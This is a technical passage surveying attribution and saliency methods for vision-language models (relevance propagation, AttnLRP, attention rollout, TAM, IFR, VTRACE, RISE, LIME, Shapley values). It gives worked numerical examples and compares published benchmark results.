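A second three-token example has two patches, mug and desk, and one text token. Layer 1 is self-attention within each group, and suppose its image matrix Ā has rows (0.2, 0.2) for the mug and (0.3, 0.1) for the desk. Scaling turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0.25), and adding the identity gives (1.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 1.25). The single text token's factor is 1 + 1 = 2. If layer 2 is cross-attention with Ā = (0.4, 0.1), the relevance is

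2 × [0.4 × (1.5, 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.75, 1.25)] = (1.35, 0.65)

The desk has a fifth of the cross-attention but about a third of the relevance, because the mug's vector already contained information from the desk. Two more rules cover later layers. The first, R(text, image) ← R(text, image) + Ā · R(text, image), accounts for the image information that self-attention passes between text tokens. The second, R(text, text) ← R(text, text) + Ā · R(image, text), accounts for text information that the image positions absorbed earlier and that cross-attention returns to the text tokens.

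Chefer and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 visual questions. LXMERT, a cross-attention model, lost little accuracy even after they removed more than 80 per cent of the image tokens, starting with the lowest-ranked.

A weakness of this formula is that the map depends on the scale of the target score. Each Ā contains a gradient, so a route through two layers multiplies two gradients. Doubling the target score therefore doubles the direct routes but quadruples the two-step ones. In the first example, this would raise the mug's score from 57 to 82 per cent of the score for "colour". For the same reason, the probability and the log-probability of "red" give different maps, although their plain gradients differ only by a constant factor. Anyone who scales up the score to avoid underflow needs to scale the gradients back down before combining the layers.

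### GLIMPSE and deep models

The update does badly on a modern model with many more layers. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) applied it to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with VQA-HAT, a dataset of maps showing where people look to answer questions about images. The rank correlation was −0.153 with all layers and 0.171 with only the last 12.

GLIMPSE, Shen's own method, keeps the product of attention weight and positive gradient but changes how it combines heads, layers and answer tokens. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradient is positive. It weights each layer by the size of its gradients times a factor that grows with depth. It runs one backward pass per answer token to produce a map for each, then averages the maps, weighting each token by its probability and relevance to the prompt.

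The table gives Shen's results. The first score is the map's average value at the 5 per cent of locations people looked at most, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean. The deletion and insertion scores cover the first 30 per cent of patches.

| Map | Height where people looked | Rank correlation with people | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
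| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Chefer and colleagues, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer and colleagues, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human map | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps beat every method on deletion and insertion. Grad-CAM may be at a disadvantage because Shen computed its gradients at the final layer, where the visual-token gradients can be exactly zero.

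Xing and colleagues had used optimised masks and found a rank correlation of about −0.2 with human maps. Shen attributes the difference in results to the method, not to how the models process images. That is plausible, but the two studies used different models and possibly different questions.

Most of GLIMPSE's advantage depends on the depth factor, e^(0.2 × layer). Without it, the first score falls from 1.014 to −0.210. This model has about 64 layers, so the last 20 get 98 per cent of the depth weighting. GLIMPSE is therefore close to a method that uses only late layers, and restricting it to the last 20 lowers the first score only to 0.984.

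This is hard to reconcile with the LLaVA-CAM experiments, in which removing all visual tokens after an early or middle layer did no harm. Late layers may matter more in Qwen2.5-VL, or their maps may simply look more like human ones. Shen chose the settings that scored best, so a user with another model should tune the depth factor again with a deletion test. As printed, the update adds R to (I + αĀ)R, which counts the old relevance twice.

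### One layer at a time: LeGrad and DEX-AR

LeGrad (2025) explains the outputs of vision transformers, including CLIP's image encoder, without multiplying layers together. At each layer, it measures the similarity between the encoder's intermediate vectors and the text vector for a caption such as "a red mug", then differentiates that similarity with respect to the layer's attention weights. It keeps the positive gradients, averages them over heads and receiving positions, and combines the results across layers to explain why CLIP matched the photo with the caption.

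*DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to models that write an answer token by token. At each layer, it computes an early logit for the chosen word by applying the model's output head, the matrix that normally turns the final layer's vector into logits, to the vector at the last position. It then differentiates that logit with respect to the same layer's attention weights and keeps the gradients for attention from the last position to the visual tokens, without multiplying them by the weights.

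DEX-AR then applies two filters. The first weights each head by the largest gradient on any visual token minus the largest on any text token, and drops the head if the difference isn't positive. The second weights each answer token in the same way, using the largest gradients across all layers and heads. In one example, the model wrote "suitcase" as two tokens. The map for "suit" covered the suitcases, while "case" received a weight of zero because "suit" was enough to predict it.

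Bousselham and colleagues tested the token filter on constructed sentences such as "I see a bus as well as a car", in which they knew which words named objects. A signal-to-noise score comparing object words with filler was 9.2 with no filters, 89.3 with the token filter alone, and 96.1 with both filters. However, the filler was always the same few stock phrases, which are unusually easy to predict from the preceding text.

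The filter can also reject words that depend on the image. In the three-token example, about half of the mug's relevance passed through "colour" or the last position's own earlier state. DEX-AR measures only direct attention to the image and counts the rest as text, so it may label "red" a linguistic token when the question's words already carry the colour information. Another drawback is that the gradient alone can be high for a patch that an attention head barely attended to, if attending to it more would have made the word more likely. The output head was also trained on final-layer vectors, so its predictions from early layers may mean little.

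The main measure is a deletion test, which removes the parts of the image that the map ranks as most relevant and tracks perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the reference answer. The score is the area under the curve of perplexity, divided by its value for the intact image, as the share of the image removed rises from 0 to 90 per cent. A higher score is better, and a map scores 0.9 if the removals have no effect.

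| Model | ImageNet: DEX-AR | ImageNet: best other method | VQAv2: DEX-AR | VQAv2: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.31 | 2.17 (raw attention) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| BakLLaVA | 18.10 | 13.50 (integrated gradients) | 1.13 | 1.09 |
| Florence-2 | 0.85 | 0.84 (integrated gradients) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| PaliGemma | 2.71 | 1.86 (integrated gradients) | 0.95 | 0.96 |

DEX-AR clearly leads on ImageNet with BakLLaVA and PaliGemma. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, nearly all the scores are so close to 0.9 that the test can hardly separate the methods. Raw attention comes second on LLaVA-1.5, so attention weights can indicate important regions fairly well even though they don't explain a particular word.

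Iterated integrated attributions did slightly better than DEX-AR on LLaVA-1.5 when the researchers removed the lowest-ranked regions first (a rise of 0.90 against 0.96, where smaller is better). DEX-AR's maps overlapped objects' outlines best on all four models. DEX-AR also placed a larger share of its maps' total weight inside the outlines than the next best method on LLaVA-1.5 (27.8 per cent against 26.6), but a smaller share than Grad-CAM on PaliGemma (20.4 per cent against 27.0).

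Some of the maps suggest that the models use an object's surroundings to identify it. Maps for boats included sky and water, and LLaVA's map for a train mainly highlighted the tracks. The models may rely too heavily on surroundings, or the method may have produced inaccurate maps. Covering the tracks and measuring the probability of "train" would help to show which explanation is right.

### Saliency to earlier words, and hallucination

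The same product can show how strongly a new word depends on the words before it. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call their version LVLMs-Saliency in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*. It takes the magnitude of attention times gradient, so positive and negative influences both count, then averages over heads and normalises each layer. The researchers compared correct words with hallucinated ones, which describe something that isn't in the image.

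Across about 12,000 generated tokens, saliency from the preceding output token was much lower for hallucinated tokens.

| Model | Correct tokens (mean ± standard deviation) | Hallucinated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion | 0.472 ± 0.136 | 0.193 ± 0.087 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 0.664 ± 0.158 | 0.355 ± 0.103 |
| InternVL, 7 billion | 0.508 ± 0.124 | 0.224 ± 0.095 |

The gaps are very large, at 2.3 to 2.6 standard deviations. The researchers also sorted tokens by saliency and found that 68 to 76 per cent of those in the lowest tenth of the scale were hallucinated, compared with 18 to 28 per cent in the highest tenth. These figures are hard to reconcile with the means, because a hallucinated token in the highest tenth would lie at least five standard deviations above its group's average.

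Word type may explain part of the gap. The second half of "suitcase" depends heavily on the first and is rarely wrong, while a new noun depends less on the token before it and is more likely to be wrong. A stricter test would compare correct and invented nouns at similar points in a sentence.

Zhang and colleagues also reduced the saliency of correct tokens in LLaVA-1.5 to a fifth of its normal level, which raised the share of captions with an invented object from 35.6 to 56.0 per cent. This supports a causal link, but weakening other connections by the same amount might also have caused errors, and they don't report testing this. A small increase in attention to recent words helped. A large increase, combined with a filter that rejects low-saliency words, raised the share of captions with invented objects to 50.2 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent for the unmodified model.

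Low saliency is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show which part of the photo misled the model. Some hallucinated words also have high saliency. The filter needs a backward pass while the model is writing, which typically adds 30 to 40 per cent to the time per token.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

None of the attention–gradient scores adds up to the number being explained. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is built so that they do. It starts with the logit of "red", divides it among the inputs to the last layer, divides each share among the inputs to the layer before, and continues down to the visual tokens or pixels. The total stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation. For a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, the usual rule is

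Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)] × Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4 whose relevance is 2, they receive relevances of 1.5 and 0.5. The small number ε prevents division by zero when positive and negative contributions cancel.

In a network made only of such layers, LRP gives the same result as gradient times input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) shows that gradient times input does not satisfy conservation in transformers, and traces the problem to attention heads and layer normalisation. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives the rules now standard for these parts.

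**Normalisation** divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so its first number becomes 0.6. With that number as the target, the derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, and gradient times input gives scores of 0.384 and −0.384. These sum to zero because doubling the vector would leave the output unchanged. LRP treats the length as a constant, so the derivatives become 0.2 and 0, and the scores become 0.6 and 0.

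**Products.** An attention head multiplies its weights by value vectors. For a single product, 0.5 × 4 = 2, gradient times input gives 2 to each factor and counts the result twice. AttnLRP gives each factor half:

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ Vᵢₚ Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

where O = A · V and p runs over the dimensions of the value vectors. The values receive the other half. The same rule applies to the product of queries and keys.

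**Softmax.** To pass relevance from the attention weights s back to the scores x that produced them, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ × [R(sᵢ) − sᵢ × Σⱼ R(sⱼ)]

For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term that belongs to no input, so relevance is conserved only if the constant term is included. When a head puts nearly all its weight on the mug, almost no relevance passes back through the scores, but the mug still receives relevance through the value vectors.

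**Activation functions** act on one number at a time, and all the relevance passes through. This amounts to using f(x)/x in place of the derivative, which removes both problems the plain gradient had in the earlier one-input examples. For the flat function F at x = 2, the input receives the full rise of 1 instead of 0. For the rippled line, the factor at x = 2 stays between 0.985 and 1.015, while the derivative ranges from −2 to 4.

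LRP needs a modified backward pass because of these substitutions. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that it's enough to change the products, normalisation and activation functions, then run ordinary backpropagation and multiply the gradient by the input. Linear layers stay as they are, and the softmax rule follows from ordinary differentiation. The altered gradient will fail a finite-difference check, so one should run that check before switching the rules on, and afterwards check that the relevance sums to the right total.

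Conservation, like completeness, doesn't determine one correct map. The half-and-half rule is also partly arbitrary because its results, unlike plain gradients, depend on the order of multiplication. For a × b × c, c gets half the relevance if a × b is computed first, but a quarter if b × c is computed first.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that an older variant, CP-LRP, treats attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. This shows what information the model used from the mug but not why it attended to the mug. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier rules break conservation because they leave out the information transformers receive about each token's position.

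### Cost and effort

LRP takes one modified backward pass, which needs about as much compute as a plain gradient. *DEX-AR* reports that its own method took 0.71 seconds per image on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 6.20 seconds for the update by Chefer and colleagues and 8.20 seconds for integrated gradients. Attention-based methods also have to store or recompute the attention matrices.

| Method | Backward passes for an answer of n tokens | What the code must reach or change | Keeps evidence against the answer |
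|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | The input only | Yes |
| Chefer and colleagues | n | Attention weights and their gradients | No |
| GLIMPSE | n | Attention weights and their gradients | No |
| DEX-AR | n, in short per-layer steps | Gradients of attention weights, the output head | No |
| AttnLRP | 1 | Backward rules throughout the model | Yes |

Plain gradients need almost no extra work on a new architecture, and attention–gradient methods need only a few hooks (functions that PyTorch calls when a layer runs), but LRP needs a correct rule for every operation. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, supports a fixed list of models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that in late 2025 this list included Llama, Qwen 2 and 3, Gemma 3 and vision transformers. In a VLM, the encoder and projector also need rules if the map extends to the pixels, but not if it stops at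 the visual tokens. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in multimodal models.

Lee and Millan Arias propose writing rules for basic operations such as addition and multiplication rather than for whole layers. Their 47 rules covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 architectures without model-specific code, but they designed the software for models of up to about a billion parameters. LRP is also patented, and LXT's licence allows free use only for personal and scientific purposes, so a company would need to check it before auditing its own product.

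## Attribution from internal activations without a backward pass

If a user can read a model's internal values but can't compute gradients, the quickest way to make an attribution map is from the attention weights alone. In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) make such maps for models that read charts. For each answer token, they combine the attention weights on each visual token across all heads and layers, then place the totals on the vision encoder's patch grid. They report that a deletion test supports the maps. An earlier method for charts, in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025), multiplied each attention weight by its gradient and so needed a backward pass.

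A total of this kind misses whatever reaches the answer through the words of the question.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout follows the indirect routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. At each layer it averages the heads into one matrix A and mixes it equally with the identity matrix I, which stands for what each position keeps of its own vector:

Ã = 0.5A + 0.5I

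The product of these matrices over all layers has one row per receiving position, and the row for the last position is the map.

Take again a model with two layers and three tokens: a patch of the mug, the word "colour" and the last position. After mixing, layer 1 has the row (0.3, 0.7, 0) for "colour" and (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) for the last position. Layer 2 has (0.05, 0.25, 0.7) for the last position. The product is

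0.05 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.25 × (0.3, 0.7, 0) + 0.7 × (0.05, 0.15, 0.8) = (0.16, 0.28, 0.56)

Nearly half of the mug's 0.16 came through "colour".

The calculation resembles the update by Chefer and colleagues, but it uses no gradients, so it gives the same map for "red" as for "orange". The equal split between the vector a position keeps and the vector attention adds to it is also arbitrary, since the first may be much longer than the second.

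The problem gets worse with depth because positions in a text-generating model read only from themselves and earlier positions, so credit that reaches the first token cannot leave it. Suppose the first token is an attention sink that receives 60 per cent of the attention in every layer. Each layer then moves 30 per cent of the remaining credit there, and after 32 layers only about 0.001 per cent is left for everything else, including the photo. Rescaling the map for display hides this loss. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* tried multiplying layers, as rollout does, but preferred the maps produced by adding them.

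### Activation maps for single tokens

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, avoid attention weights altogether. Their method, TAM, takes the final vector F(p) at each visual token p and multiplies it by the output head's vector w for the word being explained:

map(p) = max(0, F(p) · w)

A high score means that the vector at that position points towards the word. The raw map for a word also highlights objects mentioned earlier in the caption. For example, if a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the raw map for "fork" also highlights the plate.

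TAM estimates this interference as a weighted average of the maps for the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, with more weight on tokens related to "fork". It then subtracts the interference map, scaled by the factor s that makes the two maps match most closely. Suppose the raw map scores the fork 4 and the plate 3, and the interference map scores them 1 and 4. The least-squares factor is

s = (4 × 1 + 3 × 4) / (1² + 4²) = 0.94

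The fork is left with 4 − 0.94 = 3.06, and the plate drops out because its value falls below zero. Finally, a filter sorts the values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, giving most weight to those near the median, which removes isolated bright patches.

On captions by the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, TAM's maps overlapped the outlines of the named objects by 27.4 per cent. Grad-CAM reached 21.2 per cent, AttnLRP 9.9 and attention rollout 5.7. These figures measure agreement with human outlines, not faithfulness. Li and colleagues argue that removal tests don't work for these models because the text changes whenever the image does, but teacher forcing keeps the text fixed.

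A more serious objection is that TAM reads the visual tokens after the last layer, where they can no longer affect the answer. Its map shows where the model represents an object, such as a fork, which may not be the part of the image that led to the answer. Zimmermann and Boussard found in *Needle in a Patched Haystack* that similar maps, which compare image patches with words in a document-retrieval system, are fragile and often misleading.

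TAM nevertheless did well in a removal test. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to groups of visual tokens and measured how much the log-probability of the model's original words fell. The table gives averages over five kinds of task for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with reasoning. The first score measures how well a map predicts the effects of removing regions, and the second measures the effect of removing the map's top five regions.

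| Map | Prediction of removal effects | Drop from removing the top five | Seconds per ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

Average attention is only a little better than chance. vStream, Kang and colleagues' own method, starts from the same attention weights but learns a coefficient for each head in each layer, 1,152 in total for a model with 32 layers of 36 heads. So attention weights contain most of the information needed, and averaging across heads loses it. The comparison favours vStream, because its training used the same kind of removal as the test. Training took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. It used 32 random combinations of blocked regions for each of 2,000 examples, so someone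 has to be able to block attention in the model before others can use the coefficients.

### Splitting each update by its source

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, take into account the vectors that a head reads as well as its attention weights. Once the weights are fixed, the output of an attention block is a sum with one vector per source token and head:

update at position i = Σₕ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ)

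Here α is the head's attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the source's value vector after the head's output matrix. The new vector y at position i is this update plus the vector the position already had. Their method, usually called IFR, scores each part z by how much closer it brings the sum to y:

proximity(z, y) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

The bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, which is used here as its length. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (3, 1) from the mug, (−1, 1) from the wall and (2, 0) from the position itself. The length of y is 6. Removing the mug's part reduces it to 2, so the mug scores 4. Removing the wall's part leaves it at 6, so the wall scores 0. Removing the position's own part reduces it to 4, so the position scores 2. Dividing each score by their total gives shares of 67, 0 and 33 per cent. Even if a head put most of its weight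 on the wall, the wall could still get little credit if its vector were short.

IFR starts at the final vector and works down through the layers, keeping only connections whose importance is above a chosen threshold. On a small text model, the routes it found contained most of the attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by intervention. It processed 50 examples in 5 seconds, while an automated intervention method took 8 minutes.

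The score still measures a contribution to a vector, not to the word "red". In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, which builds on IFR, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They say a high score means that much of a token's representation reaches the target, but only a removal test can show whether the output depends on it.

### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

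When a model reasons in writing before it answers, most of the attribution for the answer can go to that reasoning instead of the input. Pan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain answers by Qwen3, a text model, on a task that required finding several facts in a long document. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80 to over 90 per cent. The share of key input tokens among the top tenth of input tokens by attribution was 26 per cent for direct answers and less than 10 per cent with reasoning.

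FlashTrace works in two hops. The first attributes the answer to everything before it. The second takes the reasoning tokens as the target, weighted by their scores from the first. If the first hop assigns 10 per cent of the credit to the input and 90 per cent to the reasoning, and the second assigns 40 per cent of the reasoning's credit to the input, the input's total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 46 per cent.

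FlashTrace also computes attributions for a whole span at once. Because f(xⱼ) is the same for every position that attends to it, FlashTrace can sum the attention weights over the span and multiply the result by f(xⱼ) once. This took less than 20 seconds for a 5,000-token span, compared with more than 38 minutes for IFR.

A backward pass still seems to help on text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to give each token a signed score. In a test of finding facts in long documents, it recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the key tokens than FlashTrace.

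Another problem is that text tends to outrank images. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model correctly counts two dogs, but neither IFR nor FlashTrace placed any image patches among the ten highest-ranked tokens, which included option letters and punctuation. Yuan and colleagues' three-stage method, VTRACE, placed seven image patches in the top ten.

### VTRACE: direct contributions

The first stage scores how much each token contributes directly to each later one. Yuan and colleagues call f(xⱼ) the token's write. The writes of visual tokens have much in common, so VTRACE subtracts the mean write of all visual tokens from each visual token's write, and the mean write of the prompt's text tokens from each of theirs. It then compares what is left, f̃, with the whole attention update Δ at the receiving position:

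W(i, j) = average over layers of max(0, Σₕ α · f̃ᵢ · Δⱼ) / ‖Δⱼ‖

The indices now run from source i to receiver j, and ‖Δⱼ‖ is the ordinary length of the update. Suppose the mug, desk and wall contribute the vectors (5, 2), (5, 0) and (5, −2), each with an attention weight of 0.2. The text supplies the rest of the update, which totals (3, 4) and has length 5.

| Patch | Score from the full write | Write minus the mean | Score from the remainder |
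|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.92 | (0, 2) | 0.32 |
| Desk | 0.60 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Wall | 0.28 | (0, −2) | 0 |

Only the mug still has a score after the subtraction. But if a photo shows nothing but red, every patch may make nearly the same contribution, and the subtraction then leaves little to credit for the answer "red".

### VTRACE: all paths at once

The second stage adds up every route from a source to the answer. VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ. The entries of Ŵ² then give the totals over all two-step routes, those of Ŵ³ over three-step routes, and so on. A factor γ sets the weight of longer routes:

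R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I

The series is finite because tokens contribute only to later tokens, so a route through a sequence of T tokens has at most T − 1 steps. Multiplying I + γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + … by I − γŴ cancels every term except I, which confirms the closed form.

Here is a small example with γ = 1, in which the model writes "mug" and "red" in its reasoning before it answers.

| Route from the mug patch to the answer | Contributions along the route | Product |
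|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Through "mug" | 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Through "red" | 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |
| Through "mug", then "red" | 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 | 0.25 |
| All routes | | 0.80 |

The strongest path carries half of the total, and the direct path carries a sixteenth. In the officer's cap example, following only the strongest path raised the cap from 164th to just 51st. The cap reached second place when VTRACE summed all paths, many of them weak, through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

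Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, had already summed contributions along paths through generated text. When the input includes an image, summing over paths also changes how credit is split between image and text. With only direct contributions counted, the image received 0.7 per cent of the answer's credit on average. Including paths of up to eight steps raised its share to 6.2 per cent, and including all paths raised it to 8.5 per cent.

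VTRACE turns R into one score per token by multiplying the credit a token sends to the answer by one plus the credit it receives from earlier tokens. The second factor may favour patches near the bottom of a photo, since more tokens precede them. Averaging W over layers also loses their order, so the sum includes routes the network can't take, such as one that reaches a word in the last layer and leaves it in the first.

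### VTRACE: calibrating image against text

The last stage sets the overall balance between image and text using three extra forward passes, which measure how far the log-probability of the fixed response falls when padding replaces the image, the prompt's text, or both. Suppose the drops are 2, 3 and 6. The combined drop is larger than the sum of the separate drops, so it isn't obvious how to divide the 6 between image and text.

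The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages each input's effect over the possible orders of removal. Removing the image causes a drop of 2 if it goes first and 6 − 3 = 3 if it goes after the text, so its share is the average, 2.5. For the text, the drops are 3 and 6 − 2 = 4, so its share is 3.5. The two shares add up to the total drop of 6.

VTRACE then multiplies all image scores by the same factor so that the ratio of the image total to the text total is 2.5 to 3.5. If the raw totals are 1 for the image and 14 for the text, the factor is 10. This doesn't change the rankings within the image or within the text. If either share or either raw total is zero or negative, the method skips this stage.

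### How well VTRACE works

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-VL (4 and 8 billion parameters) and InternVL3.5 (2 and 8 billion), using six visual reasoning benchmarks. For each question, they fixed one response and explained all of it, including the reasoning. They then blurred image regions, or both blurred regions and padded words, in up to 20 steps.

The seven baselines were attention rollout, IFR, FlashTrace, AttnLRP, FlowTracer, HETA and ReAGent. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* introduced FlowTracer, which traces flow through a graph of attention weights. HETA uses second derivatives, and ReAGent replaces input tokens and reruns the model. The table shows results on MMStar for the larger Qwen3-VL. Of the five methods in the table, only AttnLRP uses a backward pass.

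| Method | Image only: insertion (higher is better) | Image only: deletion (lower is better) | Image and text: insertion | Image and text: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.539 | 0.439 | 0.501 | 0.273 |
| IFR | 0.539 | 0.409 | 0.507 | 0.222 |
| FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.554 | 0.204 |
| AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| VTRACE | 0.600 | 0.352 | 0.581 | 0.180 |

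With this model, VTRACE had the best insertion and deletion scores on all six benchmarks. With the other models, it did not have the best score in every test. On VisualPuzzles, a set of logic puzzles, attention rollout had a slightly higher image insertion score for the larger InternVL3.5 (0.622 against 0.617). Rollout scored respectably here despite its 5.7 per cent overlap with object outlines, another sign that the two kinds of test measure different things.

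Most of VTRACE's advantage comes from summing paths. Without that stage, its image insertion score fell from 0.631 to 0.578 and its deletion score worsened from 0.327 to 0.362. Subtracting the means and calibrating made much smaller differences. AttnLRP averaged 0.585 on image insertion over the six benchmarks, so VTRACE without the path sum would probably have been no better. The results are therefore stronger evidence for following credit through the reasoning than for avoiding gradients. Adding the path sum also improved IFR, and it might improve AttnLRP too.

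The individual maps are mixed. When a model worked out the perimeter of a parallelogram, VTRACE's top patches covered the labels "23 ft" and "16 ft", while IFR's lay mostly along the image border. When the model was asked which snooker ball was closest to the player, it answered "white", and many of VTRACE's top patches fell on the dark background above the table.

### Encoder mixing and feed-forward layers

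All these maps stop at the visual tokens, so they don't account for how the vision encoder mixes patches. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) notes that each visual token corresponds to a place in the image, but if the encoder has copied evidence about the mug into a background token, the map will highlight the background. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) distinguishes attention to visual-token positions from mixing inside the encoder, and warns that concentrated attention doesn't show what caused a phrase. Covering the highlighted pixels and rerunning the encoder checks the map directly.

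Another gap is in how these methods handle feed-forward layers, which process each position separately between attention steps. IFR treats each layer as a single block, and VTRACE's W covers only the attention updates. Suppose one unit computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the position has received "mug" and b is 1 if it has received "red", and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only when both are present. Separate contributions that add up to 1 can't show that removing either word reduces the output to 0.

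IFR, FlashTrace and VTRACE, like CP-LRP, treat attention weights as constants, so a word gets no credit for making a head attend to the mug.

### What the serving software must provide

| Method | What the user has to read | What the user has to run or change |
|---|---|---|
| Summed attention, rollout | Attention weights in every layer | Nothing extra |
| TAM | Final-layer vectors at all positions, the output head | Nothing extra |
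| vStream | Attention weights in every layer | Blocked attention, during training only |
| IFR, FlashTrace | Attention weights, value vectors, output matrices, vectors before and after each block | Nothing extra |
| VTRACE | Attention weights, value vectors, output matrices, vectors before and after attention | Three passes over a fixed response with padded inputs |

TAM is the easiest to run on an existing server because it works with fused attention. For the other methods, the attention weights can be recomputed from the queries and keys. A map of direct attention needs only one row per head for each answer token. For the 4,000-token sequence whose full matrices take 33 gigabytes, those rows take 8 megabytes per answer token. Rollout and VTRACE need every row but can process one layer at a time, discarding each layer's weights after use. At about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 gigabytes in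 total, compared with 87 for AttnLRP, and took 0.26 seconds to attribute every generated token.

Some newer models replace attention in some layers with linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the sequence and has no matrix of attention weights. Methods that depend on these weights can cover only the remaining layers. DeltaTrace handles both kinds of layer but needs a backward pass.

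## Attribution when only log-probabilities are returned

A user who can read the log-probability of "red" but nothing inside the model has to work with altered copies of the photo. The methods for this share one procedure. Software divides the photo into regions and hides some of them, the model scores the same fixed answer for each altered copy, and the method combines the scores into one value per region. If S is the set of visible regions, the altered photo is

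x_S = m(S) · x + (1 − m(S)) · x₀

where m(S) is 1 on visible pixels and 0 elsewhere, and x₀ is the baseline image.

The regions are often superpixels, clusters of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, which follow the outlines of objects better than a square grid does. However, *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) points out that superpixel boundaries tend to run along edges and split them, even though a model may rely on the edge itself.

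Covering 64 regions one at a time takes only 65 passes, including one on the uncovered image. But if either half of a red mug is enough for the model to answer "red", both halves score zero. Covering several regions at once addresses this.

### Random masks, linear fits and Shapley values

RISE hides a random part of the photo many times. In its simplest form, a region's score is the average target score f over the copies that show it:

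RISE(i) = Σₖ f(xₖ) · mₖ(i) / Σₖ mₖ(i)

Here mₖ(i) is 1 if copy k shows region i and 0 if not. The usual version draws its masks on a coarse grid and enlarges them smoothly, so it needs no superpixels.

RISE needs many passes because randomly hiding the other regions adds noise to each region's score. Suppose random hiding makes the probability of "red" vary with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 5,000 masks that each hide half the photo, the difference between a region's "visible" and "hidden" averages has a standard error of about 0.008. With 200 masks, the standard error is about 0.04, which may exceed the effect of any single region.

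LIME fits a linear formula to the same kind of data, choosing the coefficients b that minimise

Σₖ wₖ × [f(xₖ) − b₀ − Σᵢ bᵢ · mₖ(i)]²

The coefficient bᵢ is the region's score, and the weight wₖ is larger for copies that resemble the original. With 64 regions, the fit has 65 unknowns and so needs at least 65 passes. Suppose the probability of "red" is 0 when both halves of the mug are hidden and 1 otherwise. With equal weights, the fit gives each half 0.5 and sets b₀ to 0.25. It then predicts a probability of 1.25 for the full photo, because a linear formula can't represent "either half is enough".

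The Shapley value, which VTRACE uses to divide credit between image and text, also works for regions. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the general definition:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the target score with only the regions in S visible. As in VTRACE, the result averages over every order. Each half of the mug gets 0.5, and the two shares add up to the full change of 1.

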